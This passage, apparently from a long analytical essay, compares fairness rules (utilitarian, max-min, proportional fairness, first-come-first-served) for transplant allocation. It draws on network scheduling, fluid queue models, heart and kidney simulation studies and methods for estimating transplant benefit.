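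Normalising each person's utility scale is a more mechanical way round Robbins's objection to comparing utilities between people. *Relative utilitarianism* sets each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1, then adds up the results, so it needs no judgement about who cares more. For two patients and one organ it gives no guidance either, because their scores are their chances of getting the organ, *p* and 1 − *p*, which sum to 1 for every lottery.

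Arrow objected that adding an option that everyone ranks last can change the ranking of the top options. Suppose the allocator choosing between the two patients adds a hypothetical option in which both die today. Her scale now runs from 0 to 2 years and his from 0 to 5. Giving her the organ scores 1 + 0.6, or 1.6, and giving it to him scores 0.5 + 1, or 1.5, so the added option breaks the tie in her favour. D'Aspremont and Gevers reply that the objection is weaker if everyone's scale always includes the worst imaginable outcome. For patients, immediate death is an obvious candidate, though some people regard certain states of health as worse.

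### Why QALYs settle the matter by convention

Transplant researchers mostly avoid this dispute by counting QALYs. The scale assigns 0 to death and 1 to a year in full health for everybody, so all patients share the same zero and unit. An allocator can then compare levels, gains and ratios between any two patients, and can use every rule in the table.

A utility scale with a fixed zero and unit allows rules that comparing people's levels and gains does not. Roberts gives the case of a planner who can make both comparisons but has no such scale. If that planner judges (8, 14) to be exactly as good as (10, 10), they must judge (9, 12) and (6, 18) to be exactly as good too, because halving or doubling every gap changes no comparison between people. Such a planner can't become more averse to inequality as it grows. A committee that counts in years can, so it can set a Δ of 2.5 years or treat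 the first year of survival as especially urgent.

A convention of this kind replaces the question Robbins raised without refuting him. Roberts describes the same approach with money, where one finds the income that would make each person as well off in some benchmark situation as they are now, and compares those incomes. The QALY uses years of full health instead of income, so the allocator converts five years at a score of 0.8 into four healthy years and compares patients by those totals. Estimating the 0.8 and the five years is a separate problem. Even perfect estimates would not show that four healthy years mean as much to one patient as to another.

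In *Extensive measurement in social choice*, the philosopher Jacob Nebel studies scales built by joining things end to end, as with lengths. Years of life look like a natural case, which may be part of why they feel so objective. Joining one patient's years end to end lets us compare two years with one within that patient's life, but treating a year of one patient's life as equal to a year of another's requires a separate decision.

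The decision has a respectable defence. D'Aspremont and Gevers observe in their survey that the numbers in this theory need not stand for satisfaction or preference, and they mention life expectancy as something a planner could use instead. A committee that equalises years can then hold that public hospitals should give people years, and that a year should count the same whoever lives it, without making any claim about people's inner lives. Robbins's objection doesn't apply to this view. Someone who thinks a year means more to a parent of small children disagrees with the committee about values, and better measurement would not resolve that disagreement.

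The convention has the most practical effect on the quality score, because the score reintroduces something like the quarter from the first table. If a severe and permanent disability lowers the score of all a patient's years, with or without the transplant, a utilitarian allocator sees smaller gains and favours other patients. A max-min allocator sees a worse-off patient and favours them. Under proportional fairness the score cancels, so the disability doesn't affect the patient's chance. An allocator who worries that quality scores are unreliable, or that using them penalises disabled people, therefore has a reason unrelated to bargaining to prefer proportional fairness.

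Proportional fairness is unaffected by a patient's quality-of-life score only if the score is the same with and without the organ. A successful transplant usually improves the quality of life as well as its length. Suppose that for both of the original patients a year scores 0.6 without the organ and 0.8 with it. The sick patient then goes from 0.6 to 1.6 QALYs, and the healthy one from 1.8 to 4. The sick patient's relative gain rises from 100% to 167% and the healthy one's from 67% to 122%, so the sick patient's proportionally fair chance of getting the organ drops from 75% to 61%. If the years without the organ also scored 0.8, that chance would be 75% again. An allocator following proportional fairness therefore needs to know how much better the transplant makes each patient's life, but not how good that life is overall.

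## Fair sharing in data networks and queues

Engineers who divide up network capacity have had a much easier time measuring utilities than doctors have. They usually take a user's benefit to be a data rate in bits per second, or some increasing function of it, and network equipment can measure that rate directly. Every user's rate has the same zero and the same unit. Treating the data rate as the benefit is a convention, as the QALY is, and it gives a bit of an emergency call the same weight as a bit of a film, but it doesn't require anyone to forecast a user's benefit.

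Computers cut data into small blocks called packets. Demers, Keshav and Shenker (1989) note in *Analysis and Simulation of a Fair Queueing Algorithm* that the packets arriving at a network junction also show how much capacity each user wants. They found it harder to decide what counts as a user. Counting each computer as one user gives a busy file server no more than a desktop machine, while counting each program lets people gain capacity by running more programs. The paper settles on pairs of sender and receiver, called conversations.

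Another attraction of proportional fairness was that it needed no central allocator. Computers commonly share a line by raising their sending rates in steady steps and cutting them by a fraction when the line is congested. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, extended simple schemes of this kind to large networks and proved that the rates settle around a proportionally fair allocation.

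### Two links and three flows

The standard example has two links in a row, each able to carry 1 unit of data per second. A long flow crosses both links. One short flow uses only the first link, and another uses only the second. If the long flow gets a rate of *x*, each short flow can have 1 − *x*.

Total throughput is *x* + 2(1 − *x*) = 2 − *x*, where *x* is the long flow's rate, so an engineer who maximises throughput gives the long flow nothing. Each unit sent on the long flow would displace two units of short traffic.

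Under max-min fairness, all three rates rise together until both links are full, when each flow gets half of a link's capacity. The long flow could get more only if the short flows, which have the same rate, got less.

Under proportional fairness, the engineer maximises *x*(1 − *x*)². The slope is (1 − *x*)(1 − 3*x*), which is zero at *x* = 1/3, so the long flow gets 1/3 and each short flow gets 2/3. From there, giving the long flow another 0.01 would raise its rate by 3% and lower each short flow's by 1.5%. The long flow is in the same position as Chen in the token example, who needed both a heart and a kidney.

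In *Teletraffic Theory / Fairness*, Virtamo adds a fourth member of the alpha-fairness family, α = 2, which minimises the total time users would need to send files of equal size at fixed rates.

| Rule | Long flow | Each short flow | Total rate | Total time for three files of 1 unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum throughput (α = 0) | 0 | 1 | 2 | Unlimited |
| Proportional fairness (α = 1) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 6 seconds |
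| Minimum delay (α = 2) | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.59 | 5.8 seconds |
| Max-min fairness | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 6 seconds |

The gap between max-min and proportional fairness widens as a flow crosses more links. On a chain of ten equal links with a short flow on each, max-min fairness gives the long flow that crosses all ten half of each link's capacity, while proportional fairness gives it 1/11.

### Serving whoever has received least

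Early routers sent packets in order of arrival. Nagle (1985), in *On Packet Switches With Infinite Storage*, pointed out that this gives the most capacity to whoever sends the most packets, so every sender has a reason to flood the network. He proposed a separate queue for each sender, with the router taking one packet from each non-empty queue in turn. Demers and colleagues noticed that senders of long packets would then get more than their share, and corrected for length. Their *fair queueing* works like this:

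1. Imagine that the line sends one bit from each active conversation per round, and keep count of the rounds.
2. When a packet arrives, note the current round or the finishing number of the same conversation's previous packet, whichever is larger.
3. Add the packet's length in bits. The result is its finishing number.
4. Whenever the line is free, send the waiting packet with the smallest finishing number.

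Suppose one conversation sends packets of 1,000 bits and another sends packets of 250, and both start at round 0. The first has finishing numbers 1,000, 2,000 and so on, while the second has 250, 500, 750 and 1,000. The router therefore sends four short packets for every long one, and both conversations get the same number of bits. Nagle's version would have given the first conversation four times as many bits as the second.

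For conversations that always have something to send, this amounts to serving whichever has received least. But a conversation gets no credit for time when it had nothing to send. If a third conversation sends its first packet, of 250 bits, at round 5,000, the packet's finishing number is 5,250, even though that conversation has received nothing so far. If the number were 250, the new conversation could use the line alone for almost 5,000 bits.

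Demers and colleagues simulated a misbehaving source that sent data at twice the line's capacity. When the router served packets in order of arrival, a file transfer and an interactive session on the same line got almost nothing. Under fair queueing, they got their full shares. The misbehaving source got much less than its share, because the algorithm also counted the packets the router discarded against that share.

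The method extends easily to unequal shares. For example, dividing a conversation's packet lengths by 2 doubles its share of the line. But someone has to choose these weights, and Demers and colleagues call "the politics of assigning the priorities" the truly vexing problem.

### Serving each phone at its own best

A mobile phone's signal can rise and fall many times a second, as reflected radio waves reinforce or cancel one another. Viswanath, Tse and Laroia (2002), in *Opportunistic Beamforming Using Dumb Antennas*, describe a scheduler for an early mobile data system that takes advantage of this:

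1. Each phone measures its signal and reports the data rate it could receive at that moment.
2. The base station divides this rate by the average rate at which the phone has received data recently.
3. It transmits to the phone with the highest ratio for one slot of 1.67 milliseconds.
4. It updates the averages. If they cover about *t* slots, every average shrinks by a fraction 1/*t*, and the phone just served gains 1/*t* of the rate it received.

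The last step is why this is proportional fairness. The shrinkage lowers every phone's average by the same percentage, whichever phone the base station serves. The served phone also gains a fraction of its average equal to its ratio divided by *t*. Serving the phone with the highest ratio therefore gives the largest sum of percentage changes.

Suppose a phone near the mast has been averaging 600 kilobits per second and a distant one 100. If the near phone could take 900 and the distant one 300, their ratios of current to average rate are 1.5 and 3, so the distant phone gets the slot. If a moment later they could take 1,500 and 100, the ratios are 2.5 and 1, and the near phone gets it. Each phone tends to get a slot when its signal is unusually good. Halving all of one phone's rates would also halve its average in the long run, leaving its ratios unchanged, which illustrates Nash's invariance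 to scale.

Bonald's *A Score-Based Opportunistic Scheduler for Fading Radio Channels* identifies two flaws. One is that when two phones have equally good signals on average, but one signal is steady and the other varies a lot, the steady phone gets about two-thirds of the slots. Bonald objects because the paper aims to share slots equally. But whether the scheduler is unfair depends on whether one counts time or data, because the varying phone is served at its peaks and does slightly better in data. It receives about 71% of what it would get with the base station to itself, while the steady phone receives 66%.

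The other flaw arises when a phone can use only a little data, perhaps because it waits for each packet to be acknowledged. Its past average stays low, so its ratio is high whenever it has something to receive, and the base station serves it even when its signal is poor. Bonald's alternative ranks each phone's current rate among that phone's own recent rates and serves the phone with the best rank. This requires only the order of each phone's own rates, not their sizes.

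### When users come and go

The two-link example assumes that the same three flows are always present. In a real network, flows start at random times and end when their transfers finish, so a slow flow stays longer and adds to the number sharing the network.

Suppose that new files arrive at random on all three routes, and that each route's traffic needs 40% of a link's capacity on average. Each link then has an average load of 80%. One way to maximise throughput at every moment is to give the short flows priority. The long flows can then move only when neither link has short traffic, which is 60% × 60%, or 36%, of the time. They need 40%, so the number of unfinished long flows grows without limit, although neither link is overloaded.

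Under proportional fairness, one can calculate exactly how many transfers are in progress on average in this network. There are about two short transfers on each link, along with 3.3 long ones, and the backlog doesn't keep growing.

In *A Queueing Analysis of Max-Min Fairness, Proportional Fairness and Balanced Fairness*, Bonald, Massoulié and colleagues (2006) proved in general that both max-min and proportional fairness keep the number of active transfers from growing without limit, provided the average load is strictly within what the network can carry. No rule can do this when the load is beyond what the network can carry. Bonald and Massoulié had shown this for wired networks in 2001, and other researchers reached similar results at about the same time.

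The choice between the two rules affects delay more than stability. On the small wired networks that Bonald and colleagues tested, the rules gave similar, sometimes indistinguishable, transfer speeds. At a base station the difference was large. If a station serves two kinds of phone, which can receive 3 and 1 megabits per second when served alone, and they bring equal amounts of traffic that together keep it busy half the time, proportional fairness gives every phone equal time, and files arrive at an average of 1.5 and 0.5 megabits per second. Max-min fairness gives each weak phone three times as much time as each strong one, to equalise their rates. By the paper's formulas, the strong phones' average speed then falls to 1.0 and the weak ones' rises only to 0.53.

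Bonald's earlier paper on the scheduler is more critical of always serving the fastest phone. This rule gives the highest total speed for a fixed set of users. But data traffic typically includes a few enormous files, and in that case the average speed falls to zero because phones with weak signals can wait extremely long for a turn.

Later work has mostly strengthened the case for proportional fairness. Bonald and colleagues compared it with *balanced fairness*, which is useful for calculation because its average performance depends only on the load on each route, whatever the mix of file sizes. *Large deviations of the stationary measure of networks under proportional fair allocations* (2012) proved that the probability of a very large backlog falls at the same exponential rate under both rules.

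### What does not carry over to organs

Network capacity can be divided finely. Fair queueing never deviates from perfectly equal sharing by more than one maximum-length packet, which is negligible in a long transfer. Hearts are allocated whole, so the equivalent error for a patient who needs one is an entire heart.

A phone that misses a slot gets another chance within milliseconds, and the scheduler corrects any imbalance by dividing each phone's current rate by its past average. Most patients need one transplant and then leave the list. Everyone waiting for a first kidney has a past average of zero, which the allocator cannot divide by. If the allocator gave everyone the same small starting average, the patient who would gain the most years would have the highest ratio, so the allocator would be following the utilitarian rule.

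The algorithms fit better if the "user" is a group of patients, such as an age band or a region, because a group receives organs repeatedly. The choice of group matters, though, because a rule that equalises benefit between regions can still neglect the same kind of patient in every region.

Benefit is also much easier to observe in a data network than in organ allocation. About 600 times a second, a phone reports the data rate it could receive in the upcoming time slot, and the system can soon check whether the data arrived. A survival forecast can take years to check.

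The most serious difference is that patients die while waiting. In the queueing models, a neglected transfer stays in the system until someone serves it, so an allocator who ignores slow users ends up with a long queue of them. This is why Bonald and colleagues conclude that the apparent trade-off between efficiency and fairness disappears when users come and go. A neglected patient dies or becomes too sick for surgery and leaves the list without a transplant, so a waiting list can stay the same length under a very bad rule.

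### First come, first served

An allocator who serves people in order of arrival needs to know only the date each person joined, not their utilities. Changing the survival forecasts, the unit or the baseline does not change who is served. Of the original two patients, whoever registered first gets the organ, regardless of the figures 1, 2, 3 and 5.

Serving patients in order of arrival can be read as max-min fairness applied to waiting time. Suppose one patient joins a list in January and another in March, and suitable livers arrive in June and September. In order of arrival, they wait five and six months. In the reverse order, the March patient waits three months and the January patient eight. The total is eleven months either way, but the longest wait is six months in order of arrival and eight in reverse. Order of arrival gives the shorter longest wait for any two patients, because if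 the later arrival goes first, the earlier one waits longer than either would have otherwise.

Anyone can also check whether the rule was followed, and a doctor can't move a patient up by exaggerating how ill they are. Nagle's complaint about the rule is weaker for organs, because a patient can't take up a thousand places in the queue as a computer can. But patients have a reason to join before they need an organ, and those who see a specialist early tend to join sooner. Someone also has to decide when a patient's waiting time starts.

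Serving in order of arrival works badly when packets can expire or patients can die while they wait. Packets have a limited lifetime, after which routers discard them. Nagle showed that in an overloaded network the packets that reach the front of the first queue have almost no lifetime left, so they expire at the next router and the network delivers nothing. A long queue affects patients differently because their remaining lifetimes vary, and those who reach the front tend to be the ones well enough to survive the wait.

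The argument about the two livers also assumed that both patients would still be alive in September. If the March patient will die in August without a transplant and the January patient can live another three years, serving them in order of arrival saves only the January patient, while reversing the order saves both. To know which order is better, the allocator needs a forecast of how long each patient can wait.

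## The transplant waiting list modelled as a queue

Transplant researchers often model patients and organs as two steady streams. Patients join the waiting list and leave it when they receive an organ or die. This *fluid approximation* leaves out chance fluctuations, which reduces questions about thousands of patients to fairly simple arithmetic. Hasankhani and Khademi base their proportionally fair rule on a fluid model that Su and Zenios (2006) used for kidneys in *Recipient Choice Can Address the Efficiency-Equity Trade-off in Kidney Transplantation*.

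### Streams of patients and organs

The model sorts patients into classes, such as age bands or degrees of urgency. Suppose 100 patients a year join one class, the allocator sends it 40 organs a year, and a patient who never gets an organ lives 2 years on average. Once the length of the list is steady, 100 patients also leave each year, 40 with an organ and 60 by dying. Each year one patient dies for every two on the list, so 60 deaths a year require a list of 120 people. With 120 people waiting and 100 joining each year, the average stay is 120/100 = 1.2 years.

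The same steps work for any class. If λ patients join and μ organs arrive each year, and patients survive *d* years on average without a transplant, then

- the chance of a transplant is μ/λ
- the number of patients waiting is *d*(λ − μ)
- the average time on the list is *d*(1 − μ/λ)

These formulas assume that patients outnumber organs and that a patient's risk of dying stays the same however long they have waited. Under these assumptions, the order of service within a class doesn't affect the averages. If the allocator serves patients in order of arrival, everyone who survives for about 1.8 years gets an organ. If the newest patient always goes first, 40 of every 100 get one almost at once and the other 60 wait until they die. Either way, 40% get a transplant and the average time on the list is 1.2 years. Order mattered in the example of the two livers because the allocator knew which patient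 had only months to live.

No order of service can raise the overall chance of a transplant above the ratio of organs to patients. *Efficiency in Lung Transplant Allocation Strategies* (2018) proves this limit for a model of the lung waiting list.

The formula for time on the list also shows why equal waits can be a poor sign of fairness. Suppose very sick patients survive 6 months without an organ and healthier patients survive 3 years. An allocator could equalise the average time on the list at 6 months by giving organs to 83% of the healthier patients and none of the very sick patients, whose waits would all end in death.

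Something like this happened with American kidneys in the 1990s. *Kidney Transplant Proposal Reduces Wait from 24 to 14 Months* (2000), a press release from the operations research society INFORMS, notes that dialysis patients over 50 had shorter waits than younger ones but a much smaller chance of a transplant.

*Dynamic Allocation of Kidneys to Candidates on the Transplant Waiting List* (Zenios, Chertow and Wein, 2000) was among the first papers to combine efficiency and fairness in one model of this kind. The model maximises quality-adjusted life expectancy, with penalties for unequal chances of a transplant and for unequal average waits. The resulting policy gives every candidate a score for each new kidney, starting from the expected health benefit. The allocator then adjusts the score so that groups who keep scoring low still get access.

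In ten-year simulations using data from more than 30,000 transplants, the policy did better than the American rules of the time. In its release, INFORMS gives the quality-adjusted life expectancy as 33.9 months instead of 32.7, and the average wait as 14 months instead of 24. Both measures improved for each sex, for both races studied, and for patients over and under 50. INFORMS also reports that the chance of a transplant rose from 45% to 61%. Reordering a queue can't raise that chance in a steady state if every organ is already in use. Perhaps fewer grafts failed and fewer recipients needed a second kidney, or perhaps ten years was too short for the list to reach a steady state.

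### Who gets the better organs

The model also accounts for differences in organ quality. Each organ has a position *x* from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), and organs are spread evenly along this range. A policy divides the range into parts and assigns them to the classes.

A patient's expected utility is the average time on the list multiplied by a quality score for life on the list, plus the chance of a transplant multiplied by the average years it brings and by a quality score for those years. In the class with 40 organs and 100 new patients, the average time on the list is 1.2 years and the chance of a transplant is 0.4. If the quality scores are 0.6 before a transplant and 1 after it, and a transplant brings 10 years on average, the expected utility is 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 10 × 1, or 4.72 QALYs.

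Hasankhani Kohneh Shahri proves that, under certain assumptions, the proportionally fair division is *assortative*, meaning that the class that benefits most from organ quality gets the best organs, the next class gets the next best, and so on. He assumes that an organ of quality *g* gives a patient *a* + *bg* additional QALYs, where *a* is the same for every class and *b* is larger for classes that benefit more from quality.

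Proportional fairness leads to this because it counts percentage changes in benefit. When *b* is large, most of the benefit depends on the organ's quality, so a better organ raises it by a large percentage. When *b* is small, most of the benefit comes from getting any organ at all. The allocator can therefore give classes with large *b* fewer but better organs, and classes with small *b* more organs of lower quality.

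To find the exact cuts, suppose class *i* has λᵢ new patients and receives μᵢ organs whose qualities add up to γᵢ. One more organ of quality *g* would raise the class's total gain by the fraction (*a* + *b*ᵢ*g*)/(*a*μᵢ + *b*ᵢγᵢ). All λᵢ patients share in that increase, so the allocator moves each cut until

λᵢ(*a* + *b*ᵢ*g*)/(*a*μᵢ + *b*ᵢγᵢ)

is the same for the classes on either side, where *g* is the quality of the organ at the cut.

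In the dissertation's example, 60 patients join class 1 for every 100 organs, 70 join class 2 and 80 join class 3. The value of *a* is 2, and *b* is 20, 15 and 10 for the three classes. Organ quality ranges from 1 for the best to 0.37 for the worst, so the best organ adds 22 QALYs to a patient in class 1 and 12 to one in class 3. Under proportional fairness, class 1 gets the best 22 organs, class 2 the next 31 and class 3 the remaining 47. The table compares this allocation with the utilitarian rule and with a lottery that ignores both class and quality.

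| Rule | Chance of a transplant (classes 1, 2, 3) | Average QALYs gained per patient (classes 1, 2, 3) | Total QALYs gained per 100 organs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 100%, 57%, 0% | 17.0, 5.0, 0 | 1,374 |
| Proportional | 37%, 44%, 59% | 7.3, 5.5, 3.9 | 1,137 |
| Equal lottery | 48%, 48%, 48% | 7.0, 5.5, 4.0 | 1,118 |

Patients in class 1 have the lowest chance of getting an organ, but those who get one receive the best organs. In this example, proportional fairness produces a total 17% below the utilitarian total and less than 2% above the lottery's.

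The result is so close to a lottery because the derivation drops a term from each patient's utility, the years they would have lived on the list without a transplant. Hasankhani Kohneh Shahri assumes that this amount is the same for all classes and drops it as a constant. This doesn't affect the utilitarian or max-min rule, but under proportional fairness it moves the baseline from death now to life without a transplant. The same change turned the 75% lottery for the original two patients into a coin toss. The theorem therefore concerns proportional fairness in QALYs gained, which would give everyone the same chance if all organs were of identical quality.

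It also requires survival on the list to be the same for every class, which leaves out the difference between sick and healthy patients that causes most of the disagreement about hearts. It further requires *a* to be positive, so that even the poorest organ adds more QALYs than the patient would have had by waiting. If *a* is negative, the percentage argument reverses and favours giving the best organs to the class with the smallest *b*.

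The equations for the cuts must also have a solution that gives each class some organs but fewer than it has patients. Hasankhani Kohneh Shahri proves that such a solution exists when each class alone has more new patients than there are organs, but only for up to three classes. His heart study has 128 classes, so meeting the condition there would take more than 128 new patients for every heart.

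### The American heart list

The heart study allows survival on the list to differ between classes, so it doesn't depend on the theorem. Its 128 classes combine four health statuses, four age bands, four blood types, and whether the patient has a mechanical pump supporting the heart. Hasankhani Kohneh Shahri used American records for 2006 to 2014 to estimate how often patients and hearts arrive, worked out a policy for each rule, and ran the policies in a simulation of the national list. He took quality scores for life on the list from published work on heart failure and scored life after a transplant as 1.

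He also simulated the policy that UNOS then used, which put the sickest patients first, and one that made average waiting times as equal as possible across classes. The totals are in hundreds of millions of quality-adjusted days, although the dissertation's table labels them QALYs.

| Policy | Total | Loss against the utilitarian policy | Worst-off class (days) | Standard deviation of waiting times between classes (days) | Hearts given to the sickest class |
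|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1.651 | – | 115 | 90 | 18% |
| Proportional | 1.605 | 2.8% | 119 | 67 | 29% |
| Equal waiting times | 1.600 | 3.1% | 122 | 51 | not given |
| Max-min | 1.560 | 5.5% | 133 | 83 | 41% |
| UNOS policy of the time | 1.524 | 7.7% | 117 | 153 | 49% |

The dissertation gives the losses as around 2% for proportional fairness and 6% for max-min fairness, which overstates the gap between them. It also puts the gain from proportional fairness over the UNOS policy at around 7%, but the totals give 5.3%, which is still about 22,000 quality-adjusted years over the period. The claim that proportional fairness lies midway between the other two rules is almost exactly true here, though it was less accurate for the two-patient example.

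The UNOS policy gave nearly half the hearts to the sickest class, but it had the lowest total, and its worst-off class did worse than under three of the other four policies. A sickest-first policy is therefore not the same as max-min fairness, even though both favour the sick.

Most of the gain from the utilitarian policy came from moving hearts away from the sickest patients. An earlier chapter of the dissertation, published as *Is it Time to Include Post‐Transplant Survival in Heart Transplantation Allocation Rules?* (Hasankhani and Khademi, 2021), counts days of life without adjusting for quality. Compared with the UNOS policy, the utilitarian policy added about 40,000 years of life overall, but 577 more patients died waiting. The sickest class lost about 150,000 years, while the two healthier classes together gained about 190,000.

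The chapter also tests the utilitarian policy when it must give certain groups at least as many hearts as UNOS did. Without this requirement, its advantage in total years was 7.9%. Protecting the sickest class cut that to 1.5%, and protecting the two oldest age bands as well cut it to 0.4%. I find this the most informative result in the dissertation, because it shows that nearly all of the possible improvement depended on giving some groups fewer hearts, and very little could come from better matching alone.

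### How much the heart results support

The case for proportional fairness over equal waiting times is weak. Equalising waits gave a total only 0.3% lower, a slightly better result for the worst-off class and more even waits. That difference is half a million days, and totals in the earlier chapter typically varied by 0.3 to 1.4 million days between simulation runs. Equalising waits also needs much less information. In the fluid model, waiting times depend on how many patients join, how many organs they get and how fast they die without one, so the allocator doesn't need to forecast life after a transplant.

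But healthier patients wait longest because they survive longest, so an allocator who wants equal waits has to send them more hearts. That moves the policy towards the utilitarian one, which may be why the total was so high. The dissertation doesn't report how many hearts the sickest patients got when waits were equal, so we can't tell whether they received fewer as a result.

The max-min policy raised the worst-off class's expectation to 133 days, only 18 more than under the utilitarian policy. Patients on average expected about 5,000 days. An allocator could surely have narrowed that gap further, unless a new heart does almost nothing for patients in the worst-off class. Hasankhani Kohneh Shahri describes these figures as the time from listing until death or transplant, so they may leave out life with the new heart. If they do, they are not a fair measure of how well any policy protects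 the worst-off.

The dissertation reports 292,926 as the sum of the logarithms of patients' utilities under the proportionally fair policy, which must be wrong. This policy should have the highest sum of the five, and the utilitarian policy's is 264,232. But for a given total utility, the sum is largest when every patient has the same utility. The earlier chapter's results imply about 30,800 patients, and dividing the proportionally fair policy's total utility equally among them would give a sum of only about 263,700. The other policies' sums are all within their own limits. The 292,926 may be a misprint, but without the correct figure one can't confirm that the simulated proportionally fair policy had the highest sum.

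These utilities are all class averages, and the policies treat them as known. The policies and the simulation both use the same national registry data, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when survival forecasts are wrong. The dissertation tests errors of 10% in the arrival rates of patients and hearts, and the utilitarian policy's advantage over UNOS ranged from 5.6% to 11.2% in those tests. It has no similar test for errors in the survival forecasts.

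Averages also hide inequality within a class. Suppose 100 patients expect 5 years each on average. As one class, they contribute 100 × log 5, or 161, to the proportional fairness score. If half of them expect 9 years and the other half 1, and the designer splits the class accordingly, they contribute only 110. The split gives the allocator a new reason to help the patients who expect 1 year. The designer's choice of classes therefore determines which inequalities affect the score.

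Proportional fairness gave 56% of hearts to patients under 50, more than the utilitarian policy (51%), max-min fairness (38%) or UNOS (35%). Hasankhani Kohneh Shahri defends favouring younger patients by appealing to fair innings, and suggests that the utilitarian policy favours a healthy old patient over a sick young one. But the earlier chapter's priority scores don't fit that suggestion, because they put the sickest patients aged 18 to 35 far above the healthiest over 65.

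If proportional fairness gives more hearts to younger patients, the likely reason is that it favours patients with little time left, whose relative gains are large, and that the young gain most among them. Fair innings can't be the cause, because the utilities start when a patient joins the list, so a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old with the same forecasts count equally. People who accept fair innings may welcome the outcome, but the rule would produce it whether or not they were right.

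Kidney simulations show a similar conflict between age groups. *A discrete time simulation model for kidney allocation in Germany* tests dropping the programme for older recipients run by Eurotransplant, which allocates organs across several European countries. Waiting times became less unequal for younger adults and transplant survival improved slightly, but older patients found it harder to get a kidney.

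### Merging regional lists

Patient classes can also be regions. *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (Okada, 2026) models what happens when regions that have kept their own organs merge their waiting lists. The model keeps the random arrivals that the fluid approximation smooths away. An organ may arrive when no compatible patient is waiting nearby. With separate regional lists it is wasted, but with a merged list it can go to a patient elsewhere. The allocator of a merged list can always copy what the separate lists did and also use some of the wasted organs, so there is always some way to merge that makes every region better off.

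Maximising total benefit is often not that way. In Okada's example, one region is well supplied. It gets one organ a month on average, and each month one patient joins who would gain 2 units of benefit from a transplant and one who would gain 1. The other region is crowded, with a fifth of an organ a month, five new patients who would gain 2 and one who would gain 1. Patients survive a month on average without an organ, and any patient has a 90% chance of being compatible with any organ. Okada's formulas give these results:

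| Arrangement | Average benefit per patient, well-supplied region | Average benefit per patient, crowded region | Total benefit per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate lists | 0.53 | 0.07 | 1.46 |
| Merged, largest total | 0.46 | 0.24 | 2.36 |
| Merged, neither region may lose | 0.53 | 0.19 | 2.21 |

The figures for the largest total assume that ties between regions go to the well-supplied region, which still loses 14%. Its patients with the smaller gain bear the loss. Their chance of a transplant falls from 26% to about 2% because the crowded region's many high-gain patients now rank above them.

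Protecting the region reduces the total by about 6% from its maximum. Okada shows how to do this with a single fixed priority list and one lottery. When a patient with the smaller gain joins in the well-supplied region, a draw places them above the crowded region's high-gain patients with 46% probability, and below them otherwise. The allocator then offers each organ down the list in order, without further draws.

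A regional guarantee doesn't protect everyone in the region. The lottery raises the chance for patients with the smaller gain from 2% to 17%, which is still below the 26% they had with separate lists. Patients in the same region with the larger gain do better than before. Guaranteeing that no class in either region is worse off lowers the total by another 4.4%.

In bargaining terms, the separate lists are the disagreement point. Okada's solution gives the well-supplied region exactly what it had with separate lists and gives the crowded region all of the gain from merging. Proportional fairness with the same baseline would rule this out, because the product of the regions' gains would be zero. The well-supplied region would also have to gain something, which would lower the total further.

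Okada also fits the model roughly to American kidney data for 2023, with 11 regions and one type of patient. Merging the lists and giving everyone the same chance raises the number of transplants by 2.58%, but patients in four regions become less likely to get one than if their region had kept its own kidneys. The separate lists in this comparison are hypothetical, since the United States already shares kidneys by distance, and Okada assumes a 20% chance of compatibility because the data don't determine it. He also found a list that leaves no region worse off. Its total is the same because, with only one type of patient, every policy that uses each kidney whenever a compatible patient is waiting produces the same number of transplants.

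## Estimating a patient's benefit from a transplant

The heart study treated the average survival of each class of patients, with and without a new heart, as known. An allocator choosing between individuals must estimate both figures for each of them. The usual method is to forecast how long the patient will live with the organ and without it, multiply each forecast by a quality-of-life score, and subtract the second result from the first. If someone would live 4 years on dialysis at a score of 0.7, or 9 years with a new kidney at 0.8, the kidney adds 9 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.7 = 4.4 QALYs. Most of the scores that transplant services use skip one of the forecasts or cut it short, and none of those described below includes quality of life.

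### Comparing with a patient nobody observes

Doctors never see how the same patient fares both with and without a transplant, so researchers have to estimate the missing outcome from other patients. The obvious way to do this gives badly wrong estimates.

Suppose 100 patients join a list. Fifty die after six months and the other fifty live for four years. One year in, surgeons transplant 25 of the survivors, but the operation has no effect on survival. Counting from the day they joined, the transplanted patients live 4 years on average and the other 75 live 1.67 years, so the operation seems to add more than two years. This happens because nobody could get a transplant without first surviving a year. Statisticians call this *immortal time bias*, and Lim, in *Survival benefits of deceased donor kidney transplant vs waitlisting*, warns that earlier kidney studies may have overstated the benefit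 because of it. Starting the clock for both groups on the day of the operation fixes the problem. The 25 transplanted patients and the 25 other survivors then both live three more years, so the operation shows no benefit.

*Target trial emulation* turns this remedy into a study design. Researchers write down the randomised trial they would run if they could, then find the patients in the records who would have been in each arm. They are unlikely ever to assign patients at random to a transplant or continued dialysis, though kidney specialists do run randomised trials when no organ is at stake. The International Society of Nephrology's *Dialysis or conservative kidney management for kidney failure* (2026) describes one that compared preparing for dialysis with managing without it in 445 older people in Britain.

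Rachel Hellemans and colleagues emulated such a trial in a study that the *BMJ* published in September 2026. NephJC's *Can Dialysis Outshine Transplant in the Elderly?* (2026), an introduction for an online journal club, opens with an example of the question behind the study. A kidney from an older donor becomes available for a 70-year-old dialysis patient with diabetes, who asks whether it will help them live longer.

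The records covered 64,036 people in Catalonia, Denmark, France, Norway and the UK who were on dialysis and waiting for a kidney between 2000 and 2019. As the kidney specialist Vincent Bourquin explains in Nephro.blog's *Greffer à 75 ans* (2026), the researchers set up 60 successive monthly trials. In each one they compared the patients who got a kidney that month with those who were still on dialysis and still on the list. They also separated the kidneys by donor. An "expanded-criteria" donor is 60 or older, or in their fifties with at least two of high blood pressure, death from a stroke and poor kidney function. Some donors had died by brain death and others after their circulation stopped, which is harder on the organs. These are the results for a 75-year-old patient:

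| Donor | Alive after 5 years, transplant against dialysis | Ratio of death rates (confidence interval) | Months of life gained within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, brain death | 68% against 54% | 0.68 (0.59–0.79) | +2.7 |
| Standard, circulatory death | 70% against 53% | 0.61 (0.44–0.84) | +4.1 |
| Expanded, brain death | 66% against 53% | 0.74 (0.66–0.86) | +1.8 |
| Expanded, circulatory death | 59% against 55% | 0.97 (0.70–1.33) | −1.4 |

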